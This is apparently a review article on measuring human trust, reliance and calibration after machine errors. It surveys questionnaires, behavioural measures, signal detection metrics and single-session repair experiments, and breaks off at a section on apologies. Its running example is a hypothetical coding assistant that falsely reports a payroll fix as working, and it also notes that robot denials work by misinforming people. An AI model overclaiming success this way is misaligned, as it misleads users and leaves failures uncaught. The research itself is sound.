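# Single-session and longitudinal studies of trust after machine errors

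## What a study of trust after a machine error tries to find out

Studies of trust after machine errors examine how much people still trust a robot, a car's automation, a decision aid or an AI assistant after it makes a mistake. This research is part of human factors, the study of how people operate machines, and of the newer field of human-robot interaction. In most experiments, a person works with a machine, the machine makes an error, and the person fills in a questionnaire minutes later, all in a single session. Fewer studies are longitudinal, following the same people over days, months or years.

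Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a fault in a payroll program. The assistant changes some code and reports that the fix works, but four days later the next pay run fails and the programmer learns that it did not. A questionnaire on the afternoon of the repair would probably show a pleased user with high trust, because the programmer did not yet know about the failure. A month later, the same questionnaire might show that the programmer now tests every repair by hand, has given up on the assistant, or trusts it as much as before after twenty good repairs. The assistant's false report was an overclaim, meaning a report of success when the task failed or was only partly done. If the assistant had said that it could not repair the fault, that would have been an admitted failure.

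### Trust, reliance, satisfaction and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See on which much of the field still builds, defines trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and could be let down. Reliance is the behaviour of asking for the machine's output, accepting it or acting on it. The review separates the two because factors other than trust also affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Some researchers instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and others as the act of relying, so two experiments that both report a fall in trust may have measured different things.

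Overreliance means accepting wrong output from a machine, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. Lee and See describe a case of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

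Satisfaction is how much a person likes using the machine or approves of its answers. Calibration is how closely the person's trust, or their estimate of the machine's accuracy, matches its actual reliability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the machine can do, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it.

The payroll case shows that trust, reliance and satisfaction can change separately. If the programmer's employer starts requiring a colleague to review every repair, the programmer relies less on the assistant without trusting it less. A new version that answers faster and more pleasantly may raise satisfaction without changing how many repairs the programmer accepts unchecked. After the failed pay run, the programmer may trust the assistant less but rely on it just as much, because the deadline leaves no time to write the code by hand.

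Calibration depends on the machine as well as the person. Suppose the programmer believes that 95 of every 100 repairs the assistant reports as working do work, when the true figure is 80. If the failed pay run lowers the programmer's estimate to 80, trust has fallen and calibration is now perfect. If it lowers the estimate to 65, trust has fallen twice as far, and the estimate is 15 points too low instead of 15 points too high. And if the supplier replaces the underlying model with one whose reports are right 95 times in 100, a programmer who still believes the original figure becomes well calibrated without changing their mind.

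Experiments also find that trust and intended reliance can differ. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which participants put moral questions to an AI system, presented either as a humanlike robot or as a web page. They rated both versions as highly trustworthy but had little intention of relying on either in future. Intention is not the same as behaviour, but a researcher with only the trust ratings would have predicted far more use than the participants themselves expected.

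Lee and See added three finer distinctions that matter when a machine makes errors. Resolution is how closely differences in a person's trust match differences in the machine's capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a very good system and a mediocre one about equally. Functional specificity is how much a person's trust attaches to particular parts or functions of a system. A programmer with high functional specificity could keep trusting the assistant's code but stop believing its reports about that code. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability.

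People often fail to limit their distrust to the machine that made the errors. De Visser and colleagues summarise an experiment in which participants supervised four drones whose software identified targets. In one condition, one drone's software was right only 70 per cent of the time, while the other three made no errors. Participants who were given this accuracy information trusted the faulty drone least, as they should have. But they also trusted the three faultless drones less, and checked their work more often, than did informed participants whose four drones were all perfect. A questionnaire with one overall trust score would have shown the drop in trust but not which part of it was unjustified.

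### Violation, repair and the level of trust worth restoring

Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, define a trust violation as any act by an autonomous system, intentional or not, that has lowered a person's trust in it. Because the definition depends on the person's reaction, a violation can occur later than the error that causes it. In the payroll case, the error happened on the first afternoon and the violation four days later, when the failed pay run provided outcome feedback (information about whether the machine's output was right). A trust questionnaire given before then would not have detected any loss of trust from the error.

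A machine can also violate trust without making an error. In *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a doctoral thesis on military and other human-AI teams, Kox (2025) distinguishes poor performance from two other causes. A machine may do the job correctly but in a way its user did not expect and cannot follow, or it may make a trade-off that conflicts with the user's priorities. Kox notes that research on trust repair has concentrated on poor performance.

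Trust repair is anything done after a violation to raise trust again. It is usually verbal, and *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes how researchers think each of the usual forms works. An apology expresses regret and invites forgiveness. A denial shifts the blame elsewhere and largely depends on misinforming the person. An explanation gives the reason for the failure. A promise turns attention from past to future conduct. Studies of all four have had mixed results.

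Much of this literature counts a repair as successful when trust goes up. That makes sense only if trust was at a suitable level before the error, and there is reason to think it often was not. In *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) write that people typically overtrust a new machine at first because they tend to assume it is close to perfect. Noticeable errors then quickly lower their trust, sometimes to a level that roughly matches the machine's true capability and sometimes below it. Trust can fall too low because people's expectations were so high, though later good performance may raise it again. They add that trust can also fall so far that it never recovers.

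On this account, the drop in trust after an error may be the most useful thing that happens to the user. If an apology restored the programmer's estimate from the correct 80 to the original 95, a study would count this as a complete repair, but the programmer would be as likely as before to run a payroll on broken code. Kox points out that some losses of trust are a functional response to poor performance, and that repair matters where people are losing trust in a system that deserves it. Explanations need the same caution as apologies. Lucas and colleagues list explainable AI among the features that make people more likely to rely on a system whether or not it is correct.

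The usual aim is therefore calibrated trust. De Visser and colleagues discuss repair, which raises trust that is too low, together with dampening, which lowers expectations that are too high. A study that tests only repairs assumes, without checking, that its participants ended up with too little trust.

Calibration is also a difficult target. Kox points out that people cannot measure trustworthiness precisely and that a machine's trustworthiness has no perfectly defined value. A self-driving car, for example, may drive well on a clear day and badly where the road markings have faded. An experimenter can fix the error rate in advance, but someone studying a coding assistant in an office has to find out how often it is right, on which kinds of task, and whether last month's figure still holds.

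Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a different standard that they call satisficing, under which trust should be good enough for the task. The level required changes with the situation, and a team can respond by building trust, dampening it when a robot's abilities no longer suit the job, or giving a human more control so that the task requires less trust. This standard is more practical for a search-and-rescue crew mid-mission than an exact match between trust and reliability. However, a crew may trust a robot enough to work with it and still badly overestimate it, so a researcher needs to state beforehand which standard a result has to meet.

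### Four ways to collect the evidence

Participants in a single-session study use a machine, encounter its errors and have their trust measured in one sitting. In Esterwood's simulated warehouse, for example, a participant and a robot process ten boxes together under time pressure. The robot sometimes presents a box with the wrong serial number, and a three-item questionnaire tracks the participant's trust.

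In a multi-session experiment, the researcher still controls the task and the errors, but the same people come back on separate days. A field study observes people using a system in their own work or daily life, where errors happen unpredictably and have real consequences. Both designs are prone to attrition, the loss of participants before the study ends. Attrition is especially harmful in studies of trust because the people who leave may be the ones whose trust fell most.

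A yearly survey that questions different people each time can show how a population's answers shift but not how any individual changed, even though it may look longitudinal. If 60 per cent of respondents trust AI assistants in one year and 60 per cent in the next, nobody may have changed their mind, or a fifth of the population may have lost trust after a bad experience while another fifth gained some. Someone studying how errors affect people would draw opposite conclusions from these two cases.

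Most studies of trust after a machine error last a single session. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, observes that most research on AI-assisted decisions measures accuracy, reliance and calibration immediately after exposure, so it cannot show whether an effect persists. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) similarly reports that most studies of trust in language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use set tasks or controlled settings, and that little is known about how trust develops in everyday use.

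### A model of trust over the life of a team

The best-known account of what should happen over the longer run is a theoretical model in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020). Its central idea is relationship equity, an emotional resource that predicts how much goodwill exists between two actors. The 2023 paper by de Visser and colleagues compares it to a bank. Each act by either teammate is a deposit or a withdrawal, and the balance is the sum of the costs and benefits the two have exchanged so far.

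The balance affects how the pair work together, through informal understandings or explicit, formal agreements. In the model, this work sits within a loop of passive calibration. Each teammate predicts how trustworthy the other is, weighs the risk of the present arrangement and adopts a stance, perhaps by proposing a stricter agreement or relaxing an existing one. The next piece of joint work brings new information. If it differs from the prediction, the stance was miscalibrated, and the teammate adjusts it a little. According to the model, these corrections reduce miscalibration overall over many rounds.

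In active calibration, a teammate who is aware of the process deliberately tries to steer it, which can help or hamper it. Pak and Rovira list four ways a robot can build equity in this model: repair, dampening, transparency about how it works, and explanation. The coding assistant could therefore have acted well before the pay run failed, for example by telling the programmer that it had not tested the fix on real payroll data.

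A single-session experiment can test parts of the model, such as whether an apology raises trust or a warning about a robot's limits lowers it, at least for the next few minutes. Testing the model's longitudinal claims requires studying the same pairs of people and machines on many occasions. One claim is that equity predicts the future health of a long-term relationship. Another is that miscalibration shrinks as rounds of work accumulate, which requires repeated measurements of both the person's trust and the machine's reliability. The link between the balance of goodwill and the formality of working agreements also takes time to test, because in a one-hour experiment the researcher sets the rules and the participant cannot renegotiate them.

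A test of relationship equity also needs a measure of goodwill that is separate from trust. Otherwise, a finding that equity predicts trust would only mean that trust predicts itself. Khan (2026), in *What Are We Measuring?*, shows that questionnaires meant to assess attachment to a machine often consist of items about trust or competence. Khan treats the bond between a person and a robot as distinct from trust, and argues that an established bond can withstand a failure because the person weighs one error against a long history of good experience.

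That cushioning would help a team whose robot rarely fails. It could do harm if the robot has become unreliable and its user still treats each failure as an exception, because accumulated goodwill would then hinder the steady correction that de Visser and colleagues expect. People can stay attached to a robot they no longer need. Khan cites a study in which 18 of 19 families still had a reading-companion robot four years after it came into their homes, although the children had outgrown it. Keeping an old robot is harmless, but it reveals little about whether anyone would still act on the robot's advice. To find out, researchers would have to measure both bonding and trust over time, and Khan knows of no longitudinal study that has recorded behavioural or bodily signs of bonding together with a validated trust scale.

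## Choosing measures that separate satisfaction from calibration

Researchers can collect most measures of trust without knowing whether the machine was right, but to judge calibration they also need a record of which outputs were correct.

Suppose two programmers, A and B, receive the same 100 suggestions from an assistant, 80 right and 20 wrong. A accepts 76 of the right suggestions and 18 of the wrong ones. B accepts 68 of the right suggestions and 4 of the wrong ones. A decision is sound if the user accepts a right suggestion or rejects a wrong one. Discrimination is the share of right suggestions a user accepts minus the share of wrong suggestions they accept.

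| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 94 | 72 |
| Share of right suggestions accepted | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Share of wrong suggestions accepted | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Discrimination | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Sound decisions | 78 | 84 |

User A relies on the assistant more but benefits less from it. Accepting all 100 suggestions unread would have produced 80 sound decisions. A's six rejections made the result slightly worse, because four of the rejected suggestions were right and only two were wrong. User B rejected 12 right suggestions, which is a real loss, but also rejected 16 wrong ones.

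### Questionnaires and ratings

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust. The most common questionnaire, used in 16 studies, was the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. Seven statements express trust (for example, that the system is dependable), and five express distrust (for example, that the respondent is wary of it). Researchers either reverse-score the distrust items and add up all 12, or score the two groups separately.

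This scale could easily rank A above B. User A has noticed few faults and might give every trust statement a 6 and every distrust statement a 2. User B has caught 16 wrong suggestions and might give them 5 and 4. With the distrust items reversed, A scores 72 out of a possible 84 and B scores 55. The scale has worked correctly, because B does trust the assistant less. But A's higher score is not a sign of better use, because B loses points for the same wariness that led B to catch the errors.

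Scoring the two groups of items separately would at least keep that wariness visible. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, argue that trust and distrust are related but separate, so a person can be high on both and use a system while double-checking it. In their data, ratings of trust and distrust were strongly and negatively correlated, but this does not settle the matter, because each rating came from a single question and participants may have answered the second as the reverse of the first.

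Multidimensional scales divide trust further, often into beliefs about how well a system performs, how it works and what its makers intended. Wischnewski and colleagues found that few researchers analyse these parts separately, but in two papers that did, the same event or repair affected them differently.

A long trust questionnaire can be less sensitive to a system's errors than ratings of individual predictions. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 predictions by an AI system that classified skin lesions. Participants saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in how often and in what way the system was wrong. They rated each prediction on sliders from 0 to 100, and filled in a 30-item trust scale before and after the task. The set of cases explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in the case-by-case trust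 ratings but only 0.2 per cent of the variation in the final questionnaire, which recorded a general attitude to the system that hardly depended on how it had just performed.

A single trust rating is quick enough to collect after every case or every few minutes, so repeated ratings can show when trust drops. But a single question is less reliable than a validated scale and cannot show which part of a person's trust has changed. It may also fail to isolate trust. Ventura and colleagues used three sliders, for trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its estimated accuracy, and the answers correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. Adding a trust slider to an accuracy slider may therefore provide little new information.

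The accuracy estimate is the more useful of the two because it is in the same units as the machine's real performance. A researcher can ask people how many of the next 100 suggestions will be right and later compare their answers with the number that were, which isn't possible with a 5 on a seven-point scale. Ventura and colleagues also offered a bonus to the people whose estimates were closest, which rewards care without rewarding high or low trust.

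A question that asks people to estimate an assistant's accuracy has to name a task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied 240 people who used the same simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with a different accuracy in each. A person whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. A single estimate for the assistant as a whole would mix the tasks together.

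Satisfaction ratings depend on people's prior expectations as well as on the machine. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Kocielnik and others in which people's expectations of an imperfect AI system strongly influenced their satisfaction with it. Two people who see identical errors can therefore give different ratings. The approval ratings companies collect from ordinary users have the same weakness. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, since people abandon tools they dislike, but studies need to ask about it and report it separately from calibration.

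Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not solve the problem either. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each about a system they chose. The "trust calibration" items asked whether respondents felt their trust matched the system's performance and whether they felt able to tell when to trust it. People who trusted their system more also considered themselves better calibrated (standardised coefficient 0.63). Rehman states that these items measure perceived calibration, which may differ from actual calibration. User A, who rarely notices a mistake, would probably score well on them.

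### Behaviour without the right answers

The simplest behavioural measure is acceptance, or how often a person goes along with the machine. It can mislead even as a measure of reliance, because a programmer may accept code they were about to write anyway. To separate influence from coincidence, researchers use a judge-advisor design, in which people give their own answer, see the machine's and then give a final one. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) distinguishes two measures that this design makes possible. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer.

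When answers are numbers, the usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

If a programmer expects a job to take 40 hours, but settles on 55 after an assistant suggests 60, the weight of advice is the 15-hour shift divided by the 20-hour gap between the initial estimate and the advice, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The value can fall below 0 if the person moves away from the advice, or rise above 1 if they overshoot it. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial answer and unstable when the two are close. Weight of advice does not measure accuracy, so the programmer's score is 0.75 whether the job takes 60 hours or 35.

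Delegation means handing over a task, and experiments can record it as a proportion. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) describe a planned game in which a player and an automated agent sort pieces from a conveyor belt. The player decides what percentage of the work to hand over, and the agent can sort 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the pieces in time. Trust, delegation and capability would then all be measured on scales with a true zero, which makes them easier to compare. Biswas and colleagues instead used "delegation" to mean choosing to use an AI answer that was already on the screen.

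Wischnewski and colleagues point out that someone may delegate only to reduce their own workload. Delegation also does not indicate how closely the person keeps watching, so studies should measure checking separately.

Checking covers anything a person does to test an output, such as running the code or opening a cited source. A programmer who checks every repair may distrust the assistant, may be following an employer's rule, or may trust the assistant but think a payroll too important to risk. A high rate of checking also doesn't guarantee protection, since a test on three invented employees may miss a fault that affects part-time staff. Researchers learn more by recording what the check was, whether it could have found the fault and what the person did next. Accepting a wrong repair without checking it and accepting it after a weak test are both overreliance, but they need different remedies.

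### Measures that need to know which outputs were right

Calibration error is a person's estimate of accuracy minus the actual accuracy. If an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, user A, who thinks that 94 of 100 suggestions are right, has an error of +14 points, and user B, who thinks that 75 are, has an error of −5. Averaging these signed errors across a group can hide large mistakes, because positive and negative errors cancel. Two people who estimate 95 and 65 for the same assistant have an average error of zero, although each is 15 points off. A study should therefore report the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign, as well as their direction.

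Researchers also have to decide which measure of accuracy to treat as the system's actual accuracy. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time overall may be right in only 10 of the 15 cases a participant sees. A participant who then estimates its accuracy at 67 per cent has judged those cases correctly. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with several benchmarks, including the system's overall accuracy, the accuracy people had experienced and recall (the share of melanomas the system detected). Average trust ratings on the task matched experienced accuracy most consistently, but they warn that the match could be due to chance.

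Most of the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed did not calculate an error of this kind. The most common approach compared trust in a more reliable system with trust in a less reliable one and called people calibrated if they trusted the better system more. This shows only that people ranked the systems correctly, and they could still badly overestimate both. Other researchers correlated trust with reliability across several levels of reliability, but someone's trust can correlate strongly with reliability even if it changes far too much each time reliability changes.

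A third group of studies compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In one experiment in the survey, by Jensen and colleagues, people searched images for dangerous vehicles and could pass some of the images to an automated aid, earning credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers used the aid's reliability to work out how many images it made sense to pass on. In one condition, 18 counted as too many and 10 as too few. This method gives a definite standard, but the researcher has to control what people can gain and lose in the task.

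When people give estimates repeatedly, a researcher can also ask whether they change them enough. Biswas and colleagues used a standard rule from probability theory:

new estimate = (S × starting estimate + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures)

S measures how firmly the person holds the starting estimate, expressed as a number of imagined past cases. Someone who starts at 80 per cent with an S of 10 and then sees one failure should drop to 8 ÷ 11, or about 73 per cent. Staying at 80 per cent would be an underreaction and falling to 40 per cent would be an overreaction, though we couldn't call either wrong from the estimate alone.

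Discrimination measures how well a person can tell which suggestions to reject, which a good overall estimate does not tell them. The measure needs only two proportions and is easy to explain, but it should not be used as a measure of outcome quality. If the assistant improved until 95 of 100 suggestions were right and both users went on accepting the same shares of right and wrong ones, A would make about 91 sound decisions and B about 85. The two would make equally many at an accuracy of 87.5 per cent. Above that, B loses more sound decisions by rejecting 15 per cent of right suggestions than B gains by catching errors.

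Counting sound decisions gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, although they are rarely equally bad. With the improved assistant, A would accept on average 4.5 wrong suggestions and reject 4.75 right ones, while B would accept 1 wrong suggestion and reject 14.25 right ones. B is still the better user if accepting a wrong suggestion does more than about 2.7 times the damage of rejecting a right one. That seems likely for a payroll program, where accepting a wrong suggestion may leave people unpaid and rejecting a right one takes an hour of rewriting. A study should report overreliance and underreliance separately so that readers can weigh them by the damage each would do in their own setting.

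Schemmer and colleagues refined discrimination by taking the person's initial answer into account. As *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) explains, this shows whether someone who followed correct advice had recognised it as correct or simply held the same view already. The approach uses only cases of initial disagreement and produces two measures:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times the person was initially wrong and the advice right

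relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ times the person was initially right and the advice wrong

Suppose that every case has only two possible answers and that both users wrote down their own answer before seeing the assistant's. Suppose also that each was initially right in 60 of the 80 cases where the assistant was right and in 18 of the 20 where it was wrong, and that neither changed an answer that matched the assistant's. User A must then have switched to right advice in 16 of 20 cases, a relative AI reliance of 0.80, and kept a right answer against wrong advice in 2 of 18, a relative self-reliance of 0.11. User B's relative AI reliance is 0.40 (8 of 20), and their relative self-reliance is 0.89 (16 of 18).

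A researcher who reported only relative AI reliance would rate A above B. Unlike the original table, the initial answers show that each user would have made 78 sound decisions alone. The assistant corrected 16 of A's mistakes but also led A to abandon 16 correct answers, so A had no net gain, while B gained six.

However, asking participants for an initial answer changes the task. Programmers do not usually write their own repair before looking at the assistant's, and Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that committing to an answer first reduces overreliance. Participants in such a study may therefore be more discriminating than they are at work.

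Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to tell right from wrong suggestions from a general willingness to accept. Let h be the share of right suggestions a person accepts, f the share of wrong ones, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

sensitivity d′ = z(h) − z(f)

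bias c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

A higher d′ means a better ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and a negative c means a tendency to accept suggestions. User A has a d′ of 0.36 and a c of −1.46. User B has a d′ of 1.88 and a c of −0.10, so B is more sensitive and close to neutral. The simple discrimination score depends on both sensitivity and leniency. A person with B's sensitivity and A's leniency would accept about 99 per cent of right suggestions and 70 per cent of wrong ones, giving a discrimination score of 0.29 compared with B's 0.65, despite having the same ability. This matters after an error, when a drop in acceptance may mean that people have learned to spot bad output or only that they have become more reluctant in general.

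The method assumes that the evidence for right and wrong suggestions follows bell-shaped distributions of equal width, and it fails when someone accepts all or none of either kind. Peters and Scharlau added 0.5 to every count to avoid this failure. Reliable machines also produce few errors to analyse. With 20 wrong suggestions, one extra acceptance raises f by 5 points, so researchers need many trials or a statistical model that includes this uncertainty in its results.

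### How far trust, reliance and calibration agree

Correlations between trust and reliance vary widely with how researchers calculate them. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the literature and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. By contrast, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reported correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 for trust and the rate at which people switched to an AI system's answer.

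The two results are compatible. *Adjust for Trust* pooled the interactions of all participants in a task, grouped them by the trust level last reported and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individuals, so people can switch more often on average after reporting high trust even if one person's rating is a poor guide to what that person will do. Higher trust is also no sign of better use. In the same analysis, overreliance rose with trust (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78), while underreliance fell (−0.90 to −0.74).

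Questionnaires can fail to predict an individual's behaviour. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators on a simulator with four simultaneous tasks, each of which they could hand to automation. The aviators filled in the trust scale by Jian and colleagues after each of four five-minute trials. Their scores did not predict how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they followed a prompt to do so. Task type and workload did predict reliance, with aviators delegating more in tracking and resource management and following prompts more when they were busier.

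The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Leaving it on may have been sensible at both levels, since more use went with higher task scores overall, so the similar use is not clear evidence of poor calibration. Five minutes may also have been too short for them to notice the difference. With only 17 participants, the study could have missed a modest link between trust and use. It gives stronger evidence that a trust score cannot replace a record of behaviour than that the two are unrelated. The aviators did not report a lower workload when they used the automation more. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that they kept monitoring it, which a log of switch positions would not have shown.

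Peters and Scharlau, at Paderborn University, tracked trust and performance through a period of bad advice. In one session, 131 people classified 216 images without help. In another, they classified the same images with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was right about 90 per cent of the time at first, then 75, 60 and 45 per cent in successive blocks, and finally 90 per cent again. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times during the advised session.

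Trust had fallen by the end of the bad period and did not return to its original level when the advice improved, but performance did. Sensitivity in telling the two kinds of image apart fell from a d′ of about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4, then returned to 2.0. People's reports of how much they used the advice also recovered. Whether a researcher concluded that the errors did lasting damage would therefore have depended on whether they measured only trust or only performance.

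The paper is inconsistent about whether trust rose or fell after the advice got worse. Its abstract describes a rise, and the sign of the main regression coefficient, read with the printed weights, also suggests one. The results text, discussion and conclusion all describe a fall. Peters also describes a fall, with participants trusting the AI "less and less", in *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a news item from TRR 318, the research programme behind the experiment. A fall is the much more likely reading, but it is worth checking the public data before building on the result.

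The study's other findings do not depend on that direction. Participants accepted right advice 85.5 per cent of the time and wrong advice 45.2 per cent of the time, a discrimination of about 0.40. When the advice contradicted their answer from the unaided session, they switched to it in 74 per cent of cases if it was right and 35 per cent if it was wrong. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, relative AI reliance was 0.74 and relative self-reliance was 0.65. However, the sessions were on different days, so some people may have changed their minds without the advice.

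People who reported more trust gained more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39). Trust therefore went with a greater willingness to accept advice, as in user A, and not with a better sense of when to accept it. Splitting performance by whether the advice was right also showed the effect of telling half the participants to stay sceptical. Those participants benefited slightly less from right advice, and there was only weak evidence that wrong advice hurt them less.

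Estimated accuracy is more closely related to behaviour than general trust is. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who gave the assistant a higher estimate were more likely to use its next answer. On each of 30 trials, participants saw an AI answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right and then estimated the assistant's future accuracy. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed these 7,200 trials in *The Belief Update Gate* and found a problem with repeated estimates: 67.3 per cent did not change at all after feedback.

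On average, people revised their estimates about half as much as the probability rule required, because the average combined many reports of no change with a smaller number of substantial revisions. Those revisions were on average close to the size the rule required. People who never moved the slider were off by 29.5 points at the end of a task, compared with 21.1 for the others, although the two groups had started with almost the same error.

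A person who has learned something may still leave the slider unchanged because they rounded to the nearest ten, thought the change too small to report or grew tired of the question. Biswas and colleagues distinguish three failures that an average can conceal: the reported belief does not change, it changes too little, or it changes but the person's reliance does not. In the payroll case, a programmer who still reports 95 after the failed pay run needs clearer evidence, while one who reports 80 but keeps accepting every repair unread needs a practical way to check the repairs.

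None of these experiments compared satisfaction ratings with discrimination in the same people. The case for separating satisfaction from calibration therefore rests more on the content of the questions and the analogy with trust ratings than on direct evidence. Researchers could fill this gap just by adding a satisfaction question to a design that already records which advice was right.

### Whether calibration and appropriate reliance are really measured separately

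Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way. For example, researchers have linked both concepts to the number of times a user follows an AI system's predictions. If Benk and Sokol are right, a study that finds that calibrated trust leads to appropriate reliance may only be comparing a measure with itself.

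Of the 96 papers surveyed by Wischnewski and colleagues, 18 assessed calibration with a behavioural measure of reliance, which could equally be used to assess appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and excluded several others that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI system or switching. They report that researchers have not agreed on a set of measures and use "appropriate reliance" interchangeably with "appropriate trust".

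The objection does not hold for the whole field. Most of the surveyed calibration studies compared trust ratings across levels of reliability. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration without recording reliance, and Biswas and colleagues recorded estimates and use separately on every trial. A person's estimate of reliability can also be accurate when their reliance is not, and vice versa. Someone who correctly estimates that an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time and accepts every suggestion has zero calibration error and zero discrimination. Someone who estimates 60 per cent but rejects all the wrong suggestions and no others has a calibration error of 20 percentage points and makes no mistakes.

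The objection is a fair criticism of studies that infer one from the other, but researchers can meet it by measuring both. For the coding assistant, they would record the programmer's estimate of its accuracy on a named kind of task, which suggestions the programmer accepted and checked, and which suggestions were later judged right. If the estimate improves but discrimination does not, the programmer has learned how often the assistant fails but not how to recognise when it is failing.

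Benk and Sokol's other argument, which is harder to rebut, is that all these measures require a known right answer, and many decisions don't have one. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches and asks an AI system for the shorter path. The system identifies it correctly, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. This would count as a success on a reliance score because the advice was accurate and the hiker followed it, even though the shorter path was the wrong thing to ask for.

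Similarly, software tests can show whether a repair calculates last month's pay correctly, but not whether patching the old program was wiser than replacing it. A researcher can calculate discrimination for the first kind of judgement and should state that it does not cover the second. Independent experts could rate a sample of the harder decisions without knowing which ones followed the assistant's advice. Where those experts disagree, there is no fixed accuracy to compare trust with.

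## Running a single-session error experiment and reading its result

Most experiments on trust after a machine error follow the same steps. Participants learn a task and rate their trust in the machine. The machine works properly for a while, then makes an error that the researcher scripted. Some participants then get a repair message from the machine, such as an apology, and the rest get none. Everyone then rates their trust again, usually within a minute or two.

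For *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into five groups of 80. Each participant spent 15 to 25 minutes in the simulated warehouse, where a robot picks boxes and the participant checks their serial numbers. In four groups the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten turns, so it was 70 per cent reliable. After each error it apologised, promised to do better, denied having picked the wrong box or stayed silent, depending on the group. In the fifth group it made no errors. Participants rated their trust just before and just after each of those three turns, and the researchers analysed the change.

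The experiment needs both the silent robot and the faultless one. Comparing these two groups shows how much the errors reduced trust, and here trust fell significantly more with the silent robot on all three occasions. Comparing the apology group with the silent group shows what the apology added, and comparing the apology group with the faultless group shows how much of the loss of trust remained.

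### What random assignment establishes

If a company's records show that programmers trust their coding assistant more after failures it admits than after failures it does not, the admission may not be the reason. An assistant can admit only the failures it detects, and these may be easier to fix than the ones it misses, such as an error that ruins a payroll run. Programmers who lost all trust may also have stopped using the assistant and dropped out of the records. In an experiment, every group sees the same error, and participants are randomly assigned to receive an apology or not. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in the message, so any remaining difference in trust must come from it.

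This reasoning applies only to what the researcher assigned. Before the task, Esterwood and Robert asked participants to what extent they thought the robot could have feelings. Each extra point on that scale went with a change in trust that was 0.44 points more favourable in the apology group and 0.32 points more favourable in the denial group. The link was weak in the silent group (0.15, not significant) and absent in the promise group. But participants already held these beliefs when they arrived, and people who think a robot has feelings may also be more absorbed in the simulation or more forgiving in general, so the result does not show that making a robot seem more sentient would make its apologies work better. Esterwood and Robert also note that designing a robot to seem sentient may be deceptive.

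Exclusions can also weaken random assignment. In this experiment, the researchers removed and replaced 296 people who failed attention checks, about 43 per cent of the 696 who either finished or failed a check. Some checks came with the trust questionnaires during the task, after participants had seen errors and messages. If an irritating denial made people stop reading carefully, the denial group would have kept only its more patient members. Researchers should therefore report how many people they excluded from each group.

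### What the experiments have found about apologies

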